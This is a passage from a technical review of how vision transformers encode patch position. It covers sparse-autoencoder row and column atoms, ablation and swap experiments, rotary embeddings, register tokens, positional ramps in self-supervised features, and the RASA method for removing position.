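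In the supervised ViT, nine of the ten row atoms each cover one or two adjacent rows, and together they cover the grid from top to bottom. Nine of the ten column atoms do the same from left to right. The other two atoms cover only scattered cells. The atoms that Mannes and colleagues display activate in the same band on photographs of cockatoos, a golf cart and a volcano, and the band stays in place when the patches are shuffled. If an atom detected sky or grass, its activation would have moved with the content. The pattern is slightly less tidy in the other models. For example, one row atom in SAM has a second band near the bottom, and a column atom in DINO is faint and diffuse.

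If these atoms could only be on or off, nine row bands and nine column bands would distinguish 81 regions, and a guess at the exact patch would be right about 41% of the time. A probe does far better on the reconstructed tokens, so it must also use the atoms' strengths or information in other atoms.

Each positional atom fires on 14% to 31% of tokens, while the median atom in the dictionary fires on fewer than 0.5%. There are 20 positional atoms, so three to six of a typical token's 64 active atoms encode its location.

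### Removing the rows and columns

When Mannes and colleagues zeroed the 20 positional atoms of the supervised ViT, the share of patches that a probe could locate exactly fell from 99.7% to 22.9%. Zeroing 20 random atoms left it at 99.1%. Because most atoms rarely fire, they also zeroed random atoms that matched the positional ones in firing rate and strength, which had almost no effect on the probe either.

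The two measures of position declined differently as more atoms were removed. The probe was right 95.9% of the time without the four most selective atoms and 60.5% without the eight most selective. SSDC stayed high until only a few bands remained. A high SSDC requires only that nearby patches tend to be more similar than distant ones, whereas finding the exact patch requires precise bands everywhere.

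Row and column are encoded largely separately. Removing the row atoms from the supervised ViT reduced the share of row variance explained by a linear estimate from 99% to 51%, and raised the typical error from about 0.4 to 2.8 patch rows. The column estimate hardly changed. Removing the column atoms had a weaker reverse effect, with 71% of the column variance still explained. In DINO, the same removals left only 14% of the row variance and 13% of the column variance explained. In all four models, a linear estimate of the coordinate whose atoms were kept still explained at least 92% of its variance.

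The later blocks did not restore what the edit had removed. This table gives the percentage of patches that a probe locates exactly from the tokens entering each block, with the first block numbered 0 and the patches shuffled so that content gives no help:

| Model | Block 0 | Block 2 | Block 5 | Block 8 | Block 11 | Block 2, atoms removed | Block 11, atoms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
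| Supervised ViT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.3 | 26.8 | 8.1 | 21.5 | 3.2 |
| AugReg | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 66.9 | 35.3 | 28.4 | 4.1 |
| DINO | 69.2 | 96.6 | 84.4 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| SAM | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 91.3 | 11.3 | 11.7 |

DINO and SAM provide the strongest evidence against recovery. Their intact versions still have precise position information in the last block, but the edited ones gain no more than 1.5 points over ten blocks. The supervised ViT is less informative because even the intact model has lost most of its exact position information by the last block.

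### Wrong positions and missing positions

Removing atoms could lower classification accuracy even if the classifier doesn't use position, because setting highly active atoms to zero produces tokens unlike any the later blocks received in training. Mannes and colleagues therefore tested two swaps that keep the atoms' strengths realistic.

In the first swap, a patch in row 3, column 5 of a photograph receives the positional atoms' strengths from row 3, column 5 of a different photograph, so they still indicate the right place. In the second, it receives them from another patch of the same photograph, perhaps row 11, column 2, so they indicate the wrong place. In both cases, Mannes and colleagues added back the part of the token that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen atoms changed.

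The first swap lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.7 points. The second lowered accuracy by 24.8 points more than the first in the supervised ViT, 24.2 more in AugReg and 31.4 more in SAM. DINO has no classifier, so its accuracy could not be tested. In one example, the second swap changed the predicted label from coffee pot to water jug, although the pixels stayed the same. Attention ignores the order of the tokens, so giving patches each other's positions has much the same effect as cutting up the picture and rearranging the pieces. The result is good evidence that these three classifiers depend on where the parts of an object are.

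Wrong positions lowered accuracy more than missing ones. Setting the atoms to zero lowered accuracy by 16 to 22 points, which was 14 to 19 points more than zeroing the matched random atoms. One likely reason is that a swap within an image leaves each token with two conflicting positions, the new one in the atoms and the old one in the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

That leftover part is the main gap in the account. With it restored, these were the results for the supervised ViT after two blocks:

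| Edit to the positional atoms | SSDC | Exact patch found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 100.0% |
| Set to zero | 0.25 | 67.2% |
| Swapped with the same patch of another image | 0.76 | 99.9% |
| Swapped with another patch of the same image | 0.14 | 61.3% |

Across the four models, the SAEs' atoms leave only 11% to 14% of the variance unexplained, but a probe could still locate between 57% and 93% of patches from this remainder. An SAE that minimises squared error can easily miss a weak signal that a probe can detect.

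The 20 atoms therefore contain only some of the token's position information, including the part that makes neighbouring patches similar and much of what the classifier uses. The later blocks had enough information left to rebuild the grid-like similarities, but they mostly didn't. In DINO, SSDC rose from 0.07 to 0.22 by block 6, compared with 0.86 in the intact model, and then fell again.

### From a detailed map to a flat sheet

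DINOv2-B also starts with precise positions, and Fel and colleagues tracked them through to the output. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict a patch's location from its token, using a million ImageNet images. The classifier's weights give one 768-dimensional vector for each of the 256 locations on the grid, and the span of these vectors is the positional subspace. Averaging the tokens at each location gave very similar results.

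The classifier was almost perfect in the early layers, and exact position remained readable up to about layer 8, after which accuracy collapsed. Over the same layers, the positional subspace shrank from many dimensions to about two. When the location vectors are plotted on their principal components, those from the early layers are widely scattered, and those from the final layers form a smooth two-dimensional sheet. Fel and colleagues compare this change to two codes in animal brains. In one, each place cell responds to a particular location, and in the other, activity along an axis varies continuously with a quantity such as horizontal position.

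"Two-dimensional" here means that two directions dominate. Fel and colleagues measured the stable rank of the location vectors. If two directions have singular values of 1 and ten more have values of 0.2, the stable rank is $(1 + 1 + 10 \times 0.04)/1 = 2.4$. The ten weak directions add only 0.4 to the total, although they could still contain useful detail about position.

Neighbouring locations lie close together on the sheet, so a small disturbance from image content is enough to mix them up. This helps to explain why exact accuracy falls so far while a patch's approximate position survives. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* found 20% exact accuracy in the last layers of DINOv2-B, which is consistent with a typical error of only 0.84 patches on each axis, or an $R^2$ of about 0.97 for each coordinate.

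Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, trained probes to estimate each patch's coordinates at every layer of a small DINOv2 model. In deeper layers, individual entries of a token were less closely related to position, but the $R^2$ of probes that used all the entries together stayed roughly constant.

### The cost of a signal that is always on

Superposition works when few features are present at once, but every patch has a position. In a 32,000-atom dictionary of DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that most atoms are either rare and strong or common and weak. Three atoms stand out because they fire across the entire dataset, at fairly low strength. They indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

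There may be no fourth atom for the top because the rest of the reconstruction places a patch near the top by default. An SAE's strengths are never negative, so moving a patch left and right from the middle takes two opposite atoms. Moving it down from the top would take only one more, so three atoms could cover the whole sheet. This is a guess from the geometry. It could be tested by checking which position the reconstruction indicates when all three atoms are set to zero.

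The SAE uses only eight atoms per token on average, and for a patch in the bottom left corner, probably a quarter of them encode position. This leaves fewer atoms to describe the patch's content, even if the model itself represents that content fully.

The cost to the model depends on how its other features are arranged. Suppose the position component of a token is five times as strong as a typical content feature, and the content features point in random directions. Position then shifts the readout of each content feature by a typical amount of

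$$5/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.18,$$

which is more than the 0.10 caused by eight active features of strength 1. It is also a more stubborn kind of error, because it is the same in every image. The readout for "fur" might always be slightly too high on the left of the picture and slightly too low on the right.

A network can easily avoid this if it confines position to a plane. A random direction in 768 dimensions has on average 2/768, or 0.26%, of its squared length in any given plane, so a feature can be made exactly perpendicular to the position plane with hardly any change. The share would rise to 2.6% if position filled 20 dimensions, and to about a third if all 256 locations had unrelated vectors.

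The toy models of superposition gave nearly constant features their own perpendicular directions, so we expect position directions to be perpendicular to content directions. Song and Zhong found something close to this in GPT-2. For DINOv2, one could measure how much of each content atom's squared length lies in the position plane. If the share were typically well above 0.26%, content and position would be interfering more than they need to.

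Position is prominent in DINOv2's tokens, but other properties account for more of the variation between patches. Fel and colleagues found that, within a single image, the position directions correlate with about the third to fifth principal components. Position also persists across layers, which makes them look more alike. When *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* subtracted each location's average from the tokens, the correlation between early and late layers fell considerably in DINOv2 but changed little in a supervised ViT.

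### Do supervised models lose a dimension?

The same paper compared the shape of the location averages in DINOv2-B and a supervised ViT-B/16, using 5,000 ImageNet images. In DINOv2, the averages formed a two-dimensional sheet at every layer, and neighbouring patches stayed neighbours. In the supervised model, they collapsed towards a line by layer 5, and exact position faded earlier than in DINOv2.

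The evidence for the line is limited because it comes from looking at plots of three principal components for one model of each kind. If the supervised model had kept only the row, a probe that read the row perfectly would identify the exact patch just 1 time in 14, or 7.1%. Probes still reached 20% in the model's last layers, which suggests that some information about the second coordinate remains in weaker directions, unless the probes get it from image content.

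Content could also produce the line. As the position signal fades, the averages may mostly reflect the usual contrast between sky at the top of an image and ground at the bottom. Repeating the analysis with shuffled patches would distinguish between the two explanations.

The sheet matters more if the network uses it, and attention scores offer some evidence on this point. If $m_i$ is the position part of token $i$, $r_i$ its content part and $W$ the product of a head's query and key matrices, the score between two tokens splits into four terms (leaving out the overall mean and a constant factor):

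$$(m_i + r_i)\,W\,(m_j + r_j)^{\top} = m_i W m_j^{\top} + m_i W r_j^{\top} + r_i W m_j^{\top} + r_i W r_j^{\top}.$$

The first term depends only on the two locations and is the same for every image. The middle two combine content with position, as when a patch showing an eye attends to patches lower down, and the last depends only on content. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* found that terms involving content dominate in both DINOv2 and the supervised ViT, and that DINOv2 has a larger share of mixed terms at every layer. These measurements are of the scores before softmax, so we can't tell from them how much each term changes the final attention weights.

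The paper proposes that DINOv2 recognises whole shapes better because it keeps a stable map of the image while the content of its tokens changes. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in training data and patch size. A stronger test would be to flatten the sheet inside DINOv2 and measure whether shape recognition gets worse.

Pawlowsky and colleagues tested more models, using microscope images with no natural top or bottom. They used a probe to estimate coordinates from each model's output. Among Base models with learned or fixed absolute position embeddings, the probe's $R^2$ was 0.71 for DINO, 0.76 for DINOv2 and 0.79 for a masked autoencoder. It was only 0.07 for a supervised ViT, 0.21 for DeiT and 0.12 for CLIP.

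The models with low figures may still encode position, because each probe was trained on only about 2.5% of the patches in one image, or roughly 35 to 80 examples for 768 weights at these image sizes. With so few examples, a probe can find position only if position accounts for a good share of the variation between tokens. The result is therefore better evidence that position is prominent in the self-supervised models than that the others have lost it.

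Training with labels doesn't always make position fade, either. Segment Anything, which learned from labelled object outlines, scored 0.77. Pawlowsky and colleagues note that its image encoder began as a masked autoencoder, so it may have kept position from that earlier training, or it may need position to outline objects. Mannes and colleagues provide a clearer counterexample. The supervised ViT, AugReg and SAM all learned to classify images from labels, and exact position was readable for 8%, 35% and 91% of patches entering the last block, respectively. SAM kept more than the self-supervised DINO, at 69%. Whether position survives must therefore depend on other details of training as well as on the use of labels.

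## Where does position come from when only queries and keys are rotated?

A model with rotary position embedding (RoPE) adds no position embedding to its patch tokens, so the tokens entering the first block carry no position signal. Four blocks later, a linear probe can predict a patch's row with 36% to 75% accuracy (chance is 7.1%) in the four RoPE models that Mannes and colleagues studied, even when the patches are shuffled. This information must come from the rotations, although they change only how well queries match keys.

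### Turning queries and keys

In every attention head of a Base model, each query and key has 64 numbers. RoPE groups these into 32 pairs and treats each pair as a vector in its own plane. The common "axial" version rotates 16 of these vectors by angles proportional to the patch's row, and the other 16 by angles proportional to its column.

Take one row plane with a turning rate of $\theta$ per row. If $q$ is the arrow of a query in row $r_i$ and $k$ that of a key in row $r_j$, this plane contributes

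$$\big(R(r_i\theta)\,q\big)\cdot\big(R(r_j\theta)\,k\big) = \|q\|\,\|k\|\cos\big(\phi + (r_j - r_i)\,\theta\big)$$

to the attention score, where $R(\alpha)$ turns an arrow by the angle $\alpha$ and $\phi$ is the angle from $q$ to $k$ before any turning. The rows appear only as a difference, because turning both arrows by the same amount doesn't change the angle between them.

Suppose $\theta$ is 30°, the query is (2, 0) and the key is (3, 0). If the query is in row 3 and the key is in row 5, they are rotated by 90° and 150°. The rotated vectors are (0, 2) and (−2.60, 1.50), and their dot product is 3. In rows 8 and 10, the rotations are 240° and 300°, which give (−1, −1.73) and (1.50, −2.60), and the dot product is again 3. With the same query and key, the score would be 6 for two patches in the same row, 0 for patches three rows apart and −6 for patches six rows apart.

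In this example, patches two rows up and two rows down get the same score. The angle $\phi$ can make these scores differ. If the key starts 60° behind the query, the score is 6 for a patch two rows down and −3 for a patch two rows up. Heo and colleagues point out that the learned query and key matrices can set this angle, so RoPE needs no extra parameters for it.

The full score is the sum over all 32 planes, divided by 8 as usual. The planes turn at different rates, which Heo and colleagues set to $100^{-t/16}$ radians per patch for $t$ from 0 to 15. The fastest plane turns 57° per patch, which helps distinguish neighbouring patches, but it returns to almost the same angle after six patches, which makes some long distances hard to tell apart. The slowest turns less than 1° per patch, or about 10° across a 14-patch grid.

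*A Circular Argument* (2025) shows that axial RoPE produces grid-like attention patterns, because the angle in each plane depends on only one axis. To handle diagonal directions better, Heo and colleagues built a mixed version, in which every plane rotates with both row and column at learned rates. On 512-pixel images, their Base model reached 82.9% accuracy with mixed planes, 82.0% with axial planes and 80.5% with an absolute position embedding (APE). Axial planes with learned rates reached only 82.3%, so most of the gain over axial planes came from mixing the two axes. The experiments below use axial models.

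RoPE does not rotate the value vectors, so position can change a token only through the attention weights. In an APE model, position is part of every token from the start, so a value vector can carry it directly.

### Offsets alone don't give a location

If patch-to-patch scores depend only on offsets, it is unclear how a probe can find a patch's actual row. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect*, prove a stark version of the problem. Suppose all tokens are identical, so that every value vector is the same $v$. A head's weights sum to 1, and therefore

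$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,v = v$$

whatever the weights are. The tokens stay identical through every block. A RoPE model without class or register tokens would give every patch of a plain white image the same vector, whereas an APE model could give each a different one.

This result does not apply to photographs, because their patches differ. A patch at the border also lacks neighbours on one side, which can change the output of attention. For example, a head might divide its attention equally between each patch and the one directly above it. Below the top row, the output is then the average of two value vectors. If these are orthogonal and have length 1, their average has length 0.71. A patch in the top row has no patch above it, so it attends only to itself and its output has length 1. An MLP could turn this difference into a marker for the top edge, and heads in later blocks could pass the marker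 down to other rows.

A similar question arises for convolutional networks, which apply the same filters everywhere in the image. They usually pad the image with zeros so that the filters fit at the edges. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) found that position was much harder to read from a network without this padding. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, likewise found that zero padding leads these networks to encode position and that they can't do so without it. A vision transformer has no such padding, but missing neighbours at the edges of the image can also provide information about position.

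The class and register tokens are a second possible source of position information. RoPE doesn't rotate them, so they behave like tokens at the point where all angles are zero, and a patch's attention score with them depends on its actual row. In the 30° plane, a patch query of (2, 0) and a class token key of (3, 0) give a score of 6 if the patch is in row 0, zero if it is in row 3 and −6 if it is in row 6.

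### The border and the registers

Mannes and colleagues tested both sources on four models. Heo and colleagues, who work at Naver, trained two of them, the classifiers naver ViT-B and naver ViT-S. The third, reg1-gap, is a Base-size classifier with one register token, and the fourth is the Base version of DINOv3, with a class token and four registers. All the results come from one October 2026 preprint and were obtained with images of 224 × 224 pixels.

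For tokens entering block 4, probes identified the row or column of patches at the corresponding border with 95% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell steadily towards the centre, where it was 14% to 56%. At block 11, it was still higher at the border than at the centre.

Even without extra information, border rows would be somewhat easier to identify, because a probe can mistake them for a neighbour on only one side. If errors were equally large everywhere, a probe with accuracy $p$ at the centre would have an accuracy of about $(1+p)/2$ at the border. That gives 57% to 78% for these models, well below what Mannes and colleagues measured, so the border seems to supply extra information.

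They then prevented patches from attending to the class and register tokens in every block. Border accuracy at block 4 stayed between 72% and 91%, so these tokens can't be the only source. But the percentage of patches that a probe could locate exactly fell by more than half in every model:

| Model | Exact patch found, intact | Exact patch found, extra tokens blocked | SSDC, intact | SSDC, extra tokens blocked |
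|---|---|---|---|---|
| naver ViT-B | 28.4% | 11.5% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| naver ViT-S | 15.6% | 7.2% | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| reg1-gap | 31.6% | 13.5% | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| DINOv3-B | 31.9% | 5.5% | 0.95 | 0.19 |

SSDC, the correlation between token similarity and closeness on the grid, fell by four-fifths in DINOv3. By block 11 it had returned to normal in the other three models, but in DINOv3 it was 0.54 instead of 0.85.

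Mannes and colleagues conclude that the border anchors absolute position and that the extra tokens add to it. This probably understates the role of the registers in DINOv3. Blocking attention to those tokens is a crude edit, though, because the heads must redirect all the weight they would have given them. A gentler test would replace each patch's score for a register with the average over all locations, removing the position signal while keeping the register's content.

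Shi and colleagues' comparison of overlapping crops indirectly supports a large role for DINOv3's extra tokens. Giving matching patches the same position in both crops made their tokens nearly identical. If this correction shifts every position in a crop by the same amount, it leaves the offsets between patches unchanged and can affect only the attention scores between patches and the extra tokens, which are not rotated. The whole gain in similarity would then have to come through those extra tokens. In MLCD, another RoPE model, the same correction raised similarity only from 0.68 to 0.72.

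### Switching rotations off

Replacing a plane's rotation with no rotation removes its position signal exactly, and the edit can target one axis, one block or one head. Mannes and colleagues first switched off all the row planes or all the column planes in every block, then trained probes on the tokens entering block 4:

| Model | Row probe: intact | Row planes off | Column planes off | Column probe: intact | Row planes off | Column planes off |
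|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| naver ViT-B | 65.5% | 7.8% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 63.4% | 7.8% |
| reg1-gap | 69.7% | 7.8% | 74.2% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 7.6% |
| DINOv3-B | 75.4% | 8.2% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 70.3% | 8.3% |
| naver ViT-S | 36.0% | 7.8% | 31.0% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 7.9% |

The fall to chance is guaranteed, because a network without row rotations cannot distinguish the rows of a shuffled image. The more informative result is that the other coordinate remains almost as easy to read. In three of the models, the row even became easier to read without the column planes. Row and column are least separate in DINOv3, where removing the row planes lowered the column probe's score by seven points.

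As a control, Mannes and colleagues removed 16 random planes from two of the models. Probe accuracy stayed above chance for both row and column. In naver ViT-B, removing the random planes lowered SSDC to 0.05, further than removing either axis did, but the probes still predicted row and column with about 41% accuracy. SSDC is therefore a poor measure of how much position information remains.

### Building position again

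In the next experiment, Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in blocks 0 to 5 and restored them from block 6, so the tokens entering block 6 had no position signal. In the tokens entering block 11, SSDC had recovered 50% to 71% of the gap between its value without any rotations and its normal value. Only five blocks, 6 to 10, contributed to this recovery.

The depth at which position matters differs between models:

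| Rotations off in blocks | naver ViT-B | DINOv3-B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| 0–5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0–8 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 6–11 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

The values are fractions of the normal SSDC at block 11. Naver ViT-B ends up with as much spatial structure as usual without the rotations in its first three blocks, but loses more without the later rotations. DINOv3 builds most of its spatial structure early and keeps it.

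The coordinates recovered less well than SSDC. When only one axis was missing from blocks 0 to 5, the probe for that axis regained 21% to 47% of its normal advantage over chance by block 11. Rows recovered better than columns in all four models, most clearly in naver ViT-B (47% against 22%).

Position is rebuilt because the restored rotations supply it again, not because the network repairs damage. Surprisingly, blocks trained on tokens that already carry position can still use the rotations when the tokens don't carry it.

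### Which heads do the rebuilding?

Mannes and colleagues repeated the recovery experiment while keeping one head's rotations off in blocks 6 to 11. Most of the heads that mattered mainly restored position along one axis. With head 6's rotations off in naver ViT-B, the row probe lost 5.2 points and the column probe 0.1. With head 2's off in DINOv3, the column probe lost 9.3 points and the row probe 0.9. Differences below about 1.2 points could be noise. One DINOv3 head affected both axes about equally, and the most important head for SSDC in naver ViT-S affected neither axis by more than the noise.

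However, "head 6" refers to the head numbered 6 in each of six blocks, and these six heads share no weights. One of them could be responsible for the whole effect, and switching off one head in one block at a time would show whether this is so. It is also unclear what the heads compute. The two most important rebuilding heads in each model attend to nearer patches, and spread their attention less widely, than the heads that matter most for building position in the early blocks.

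Three of the models are classifiers, so Mannes and colleagues could also measure the effect on ImageNet accuracy. For each model, they chose the head with the largest effect on SSDC before looking at accuracy:

| Rotations | naver ViT-B | reg1-gap | naver ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 84.6% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Off in blocks 0–5 | 70.5% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| Also off for the chosen head in blocks 6–11 | 66.2% | 50.5% | 41.1% |
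| Off in every block | 38.8% | 29.5% | 24.0% |

Removing the chosen head lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points, more than removing any other head in the same model. If SSDC were unrelated to a head's effect on accuracy, the chosen head would rank first in all three models with a probability of 1 in 864. However, its lead over the next head was only about one point. With the early rotations intact, removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, so the models hardly depend on this head under normal conditions.

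A second control tested whether accuracy fell only because the heads received unfamiliar scores. It kept the rotations but assigned them to the wrong patches. For the chosen heads, this lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.2 points, nearly as much as removing the rotations. Misassigning the rotations in every block lowered accuracy slightly more than removing them all. The loss of correct positions is therefore the most likely cause. The result for naver ViT-S is harder to explain, since its chosen head had the largest effect on accuracy but no clear effect on either coordinate.

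### Storing position or recomputing it

DeiT-III, which uses APE, and naver ViT-B, which uses RoPE, offer the fairest comparison of the two encodings because they share a training recipe and both classify about 84.6% of images correctly. In DeiT-III, SSDC is already 0.57 in the tokens entering the first block and peaks at 0.84 around blocks 5 and 6. In naver ViT-B, it starts at 0.03 and reaches 0.46. Mannes found the same early peak with APE and gradual rise with RoPE in small models trained from scratch.

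Both models depend heavily on position. Removing the embedding from DeiT-III lowers its accuracy to 23.5%, and removing every rotation from naver ViT-B lowers it to 38.8%. The models differ in how well they recover from an edit partway through the network. When Mannes and colleagues removed the row and column atoms from APE models after two blocks, the later blocks did not restore them, whereas RoPE models rebuilt much of their spatial structure.

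This is largely because only a RoPE model receives position again in every block. A closer comparison would withhold DeiT-III's position embedding at the start and add it to the tokens entering block 6. If SSDC then recovered, the ability to rebuild would come from when the model receives position rather than from rotation itself.

Mannes and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for row and column atoms in RoPE models, and found none as selective as those in APE models. This is only weak evidence that no such atoms exist, because the SAE itself distorts the structure they wanted to study. In naver ViT-B, passing the tokens through the SAE raised SSDC by up to 0.21 before they had removed anything.

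Only DeiT-III and naver ViT-B share a training recipe, and all the models are Small or Base size. The measurements may also change with resolution. When models trained at 224 pixels were given 320-pixel images, SSDC in the last block fell by about a third, while accuracy barely changed.

### Readable position that the model can't use

One of the models that Heo and colleagues trained has both an added embedding and rotations. Mannes and colleagues removed each in turn and measured position in the tokens entering block 4 and block 11:

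| Hybrid ViT-B | Exact patch found, block 4 | SSDC, block 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 85.1% | 0.43 |
| Rotations off | 88.6% | 0.09 |
| Embedding removed | 4.1% | 0.42 |

In the hybrid, the position embedding supplies the early spatial structure and the rotations supply the late structure. The early structure seems to depend on the embedding because a probe locates only 4.1% of patches when the embedding is removed, compared with 28.4% in naver ViT-B, which was trained without one.

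Switching off the rotations makes exact position slightly easier for a probe to read at block 4, but the model's accuracy falls from 80.5% to 37.4%. The probe is trained afresh to find position wherever it lies in the token, whereas the model's heads have fixed weights, trained to find a patch's neighbours from the angles between queries and keys. With rotations, a head that attends to the patch immediately to the left gives that patch a higher score because of its offset. Without them, the head could find the patch only by matching "column 5" in one token with "column 4" in another, which its weights may never have learned to do.

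Some of the drop in accuracy could still come from attention scores unlike those in training. Assigning rotations to the wrong patches, as in the RoPE-only models, would test this in the hybrid too. Another test would be to train the hybrid briefly without rotations. If accuracy recovered quickly, the later blocks would need only small changes to use the position information already in the tokens.

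## Why does position remain in the output features, and what happens when it is removed?

DINOv2 gives different tokens to patches on the left and right of an image even when the image looks much the same throughout, as in an electron microscope image of a battery electrode. Pawlowsky and colleagues ran 100 fairly uniform microscope images through the Small version, whose tokens have 384 numbers, and examined each entry of the output tokens separately. Some entries form ramps, with values that rise steadily along a diagonal or outwards from the centre, and the same entries do this whatever the image shows.

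A linear probe on all 384 entries together recovers a patch's left-right or up-down position with an R² of about 0.8 or more, and its distance from the centre about as well. No weighted sum of row and column gives that distance, so the positional sheet in DINOv2's output can't be perfectly flat.

The ramps matter most when labels are scarce. A materials scientist might mark a few pores and a few solid particles in an image and let a classifier label the remaining pixels. If most of the marked pores are on the left, the classifier can learn to label pixels as pore because they are on the left, whatever they show.

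Position also affects how tokens from ordinary photographs group together. *Franca* (Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues, 2025) sorted patch tokens from everyday scenes into about 65,000 clusters. With DINOv2, many clusters contained patches from only one part of the grid. Some of this grouping may come from content, since a cluster of sky patches would lie near the top in any model.

### Which models have the ramps?

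Pawlowsky and colleagues fitted probes for row and column to the outputs of eleven models, on microscope images, photographs of textures, and random noise. These are the R² values for ten of them:

| Model | Position signal | Microscope images | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-B | APE | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2-S | APE | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2-B | APE | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
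| DINOv3-S+ | RoPE | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| MAE-B | APE | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Segment Anything | APE | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Supervised ViT-B | APE | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| DeiT-B | APE | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| CLIP-B | APE | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| EVA-02-B | RoPE | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.10 |

A negative value means that the probe predicted new patches worse than a constant guess would have.

DINOv3 has the highest position scores, even though its developers randomly varied the patch coordinates during training, partly to keep position out of the features. DINOv3 and EVA-02 both use rotary encoding, but EVA-02 has almost no readable position, so the type of encoding alone doesn't determine how much position remains. The type of encoding does seem to affect where the ramps develop, since single entries become more positional with depth in DINOv3 and less positional with depth in DINOv2.

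To check which encodings can produce ramps, Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to output each location's coordinates from a fixed 32 × 32 grid of random values. The layer succeeded with learned vectors, sine and cosine vectors, and RoPE, but failed without a position signal and with ALiBi, which only makes distant tokens count less in attention.

### Why would training keep position?

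Most of the ramps are in self-supervised models, and Pawlowsky and colleagues say they can't yet explain why. DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder may have them because a model has to know where a hidden patch was in order to predict its content. That couldn't explain the original DINO, which never predicts hidden patches and still scores 0.71. Segment Anything also has a ramp, even though it learned from labelled outlines.

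*INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the positional effect in DINOv3 may come from Gram anchoring, a penalty that keeps similarities between patches close to those of an earlier checkpoint. If that checkpoint already made nearby patches similar because of their location, the penalty would preserve the effect. The paper doesn't test this, and it adds that the change of position encoding may also contribute. DINOv2 has ramps without Gram anchoring, so the penalty could at most explain why the ramps in DINOv3 are stronger. Probing two DINOv3 models, one trained with the penalty and one without, would test this.

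Position may also stand out on uniform images because their tokens contain little else. For example, position might contribute 1 unit of variance in every image, while content contributes 9 units in a photograph and 0.25 in a microscope image. The same position signal would then account for 10% of the variance in the photograph and 80% in the microscope image. Cuttano and colleagues likewise saw false matches between images mainly in plain background regions. The probe scores only partly fit this account, because both DINOv2 models score higher on noise than on textures, as expected, but DINO scores slightly lower on noise.

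### Early remedies

The simplest remedy is to set the ramp entries to zero. When Pawlowsky and colleagues zeroed the four most positional entries of DINOv2-S, R² fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, so many other entries must also carry position.

Yang and colleagues made an earlier attempt in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, where they split tokens into content and location to remove blotches from feature maps. The blotches resembled the model's output for an empty image. The split needs many crops of every image, so they also trained a small network to denoise the tokens in one pass. Pawlowsky and colleagues tested this network on DINOv2-S and measured an R² of 0.80. The network weakened the left-right ramp but strengthened the up-down one.

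### Subtracting the directions that predict position

Venkataramanan and colleagues remove position from their own model, Franca, with a method called RASA (Removal of Absolute Spatial Attributes). The model itself stays frozen. A linear probe with a sigmoid output, which keeps predictions between 0 and 1, learns to predict each patch's row and column from its token. The probe's two weight vectors give a row direction and a column direction. The Gram–Schmidt procedure makes them orthonormal, meaning that both have length 1 and they are at right angles. If $u_r$ and $u_c$ are the results, the cleaned token is

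$$a' = a - (a \cdot u_r)\,u_r - (a \cdot u_c)\,u_c.$$

For example, suppose the probe's weight vectors are (0, 2, 0) for rows and (3, 1, 4) for columns. Scaling the first to length 1 gives $u_r = (0, 1, 0)$. Removing the part of the second that lies along $u_r$ leaves (3, 0, 4), and dividing this by its length, 5, gives $u_c = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$.

Now take a token made of 10 parts "fur" along (1, 0, 0), 5 parts row position and 5 parts column position:

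$$a = 10\,(1,0,0) + 5\,(0,1,0) + 5\,(0.6,0,0.8) = (13, 5, 4).$$

Its dot products with $u_r$ and $u_c$ are 5 and 11. Subtracting both components leaves

$$a' = (13,5,4) - (0,5,0) - (6.6,0,8.8) = (6.4, 0, -4.8).$$

Removing position also removed part of the fur component. Of the 11 units along the column direction, 5 came from position and 6 came from fur, because the fur direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the column direction. The remaining fur component has length 8 instead of 10. A sky token with −10 in place of 10 would end up at (−6.4, 0, 4.8), exactly opposite the fur token, so the two would still be easy to tell apart. If the fur direction had been at right angles to both position directions, the fur component would have been unchanged.

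After one subtraction, a probe can usually still read some position from the tokens. Several directions may carry the same coordinate, and the probe gives most weight to those with the least interference. RASA therefore trains a new probe on the cleaned tokens and subtracts again, for eight rounds in the main experiments. This removes at most 16 of the 768 directions in a Base model. Each subtraction is a matrix multiplication, so all eight can be combined into one matrix and merged into the last layer's weights, which adds no computation when the model runs. About 10,000 images are enough to train the probes.

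The improvement is small. Segmentation scores here are mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area where prediction and truth agree by the area that either covers, then averages over classes. These are the results for the Base model, in percent:

| Test | Without RASA | With RASA |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, Pascal VOC | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| Nearest neighbours, ADE20K | 35.0 | 35.3 |
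| Trained linear layer, Pascal VOC | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| Trained linear layer, ADE20K | 46.0 | 46.0 |

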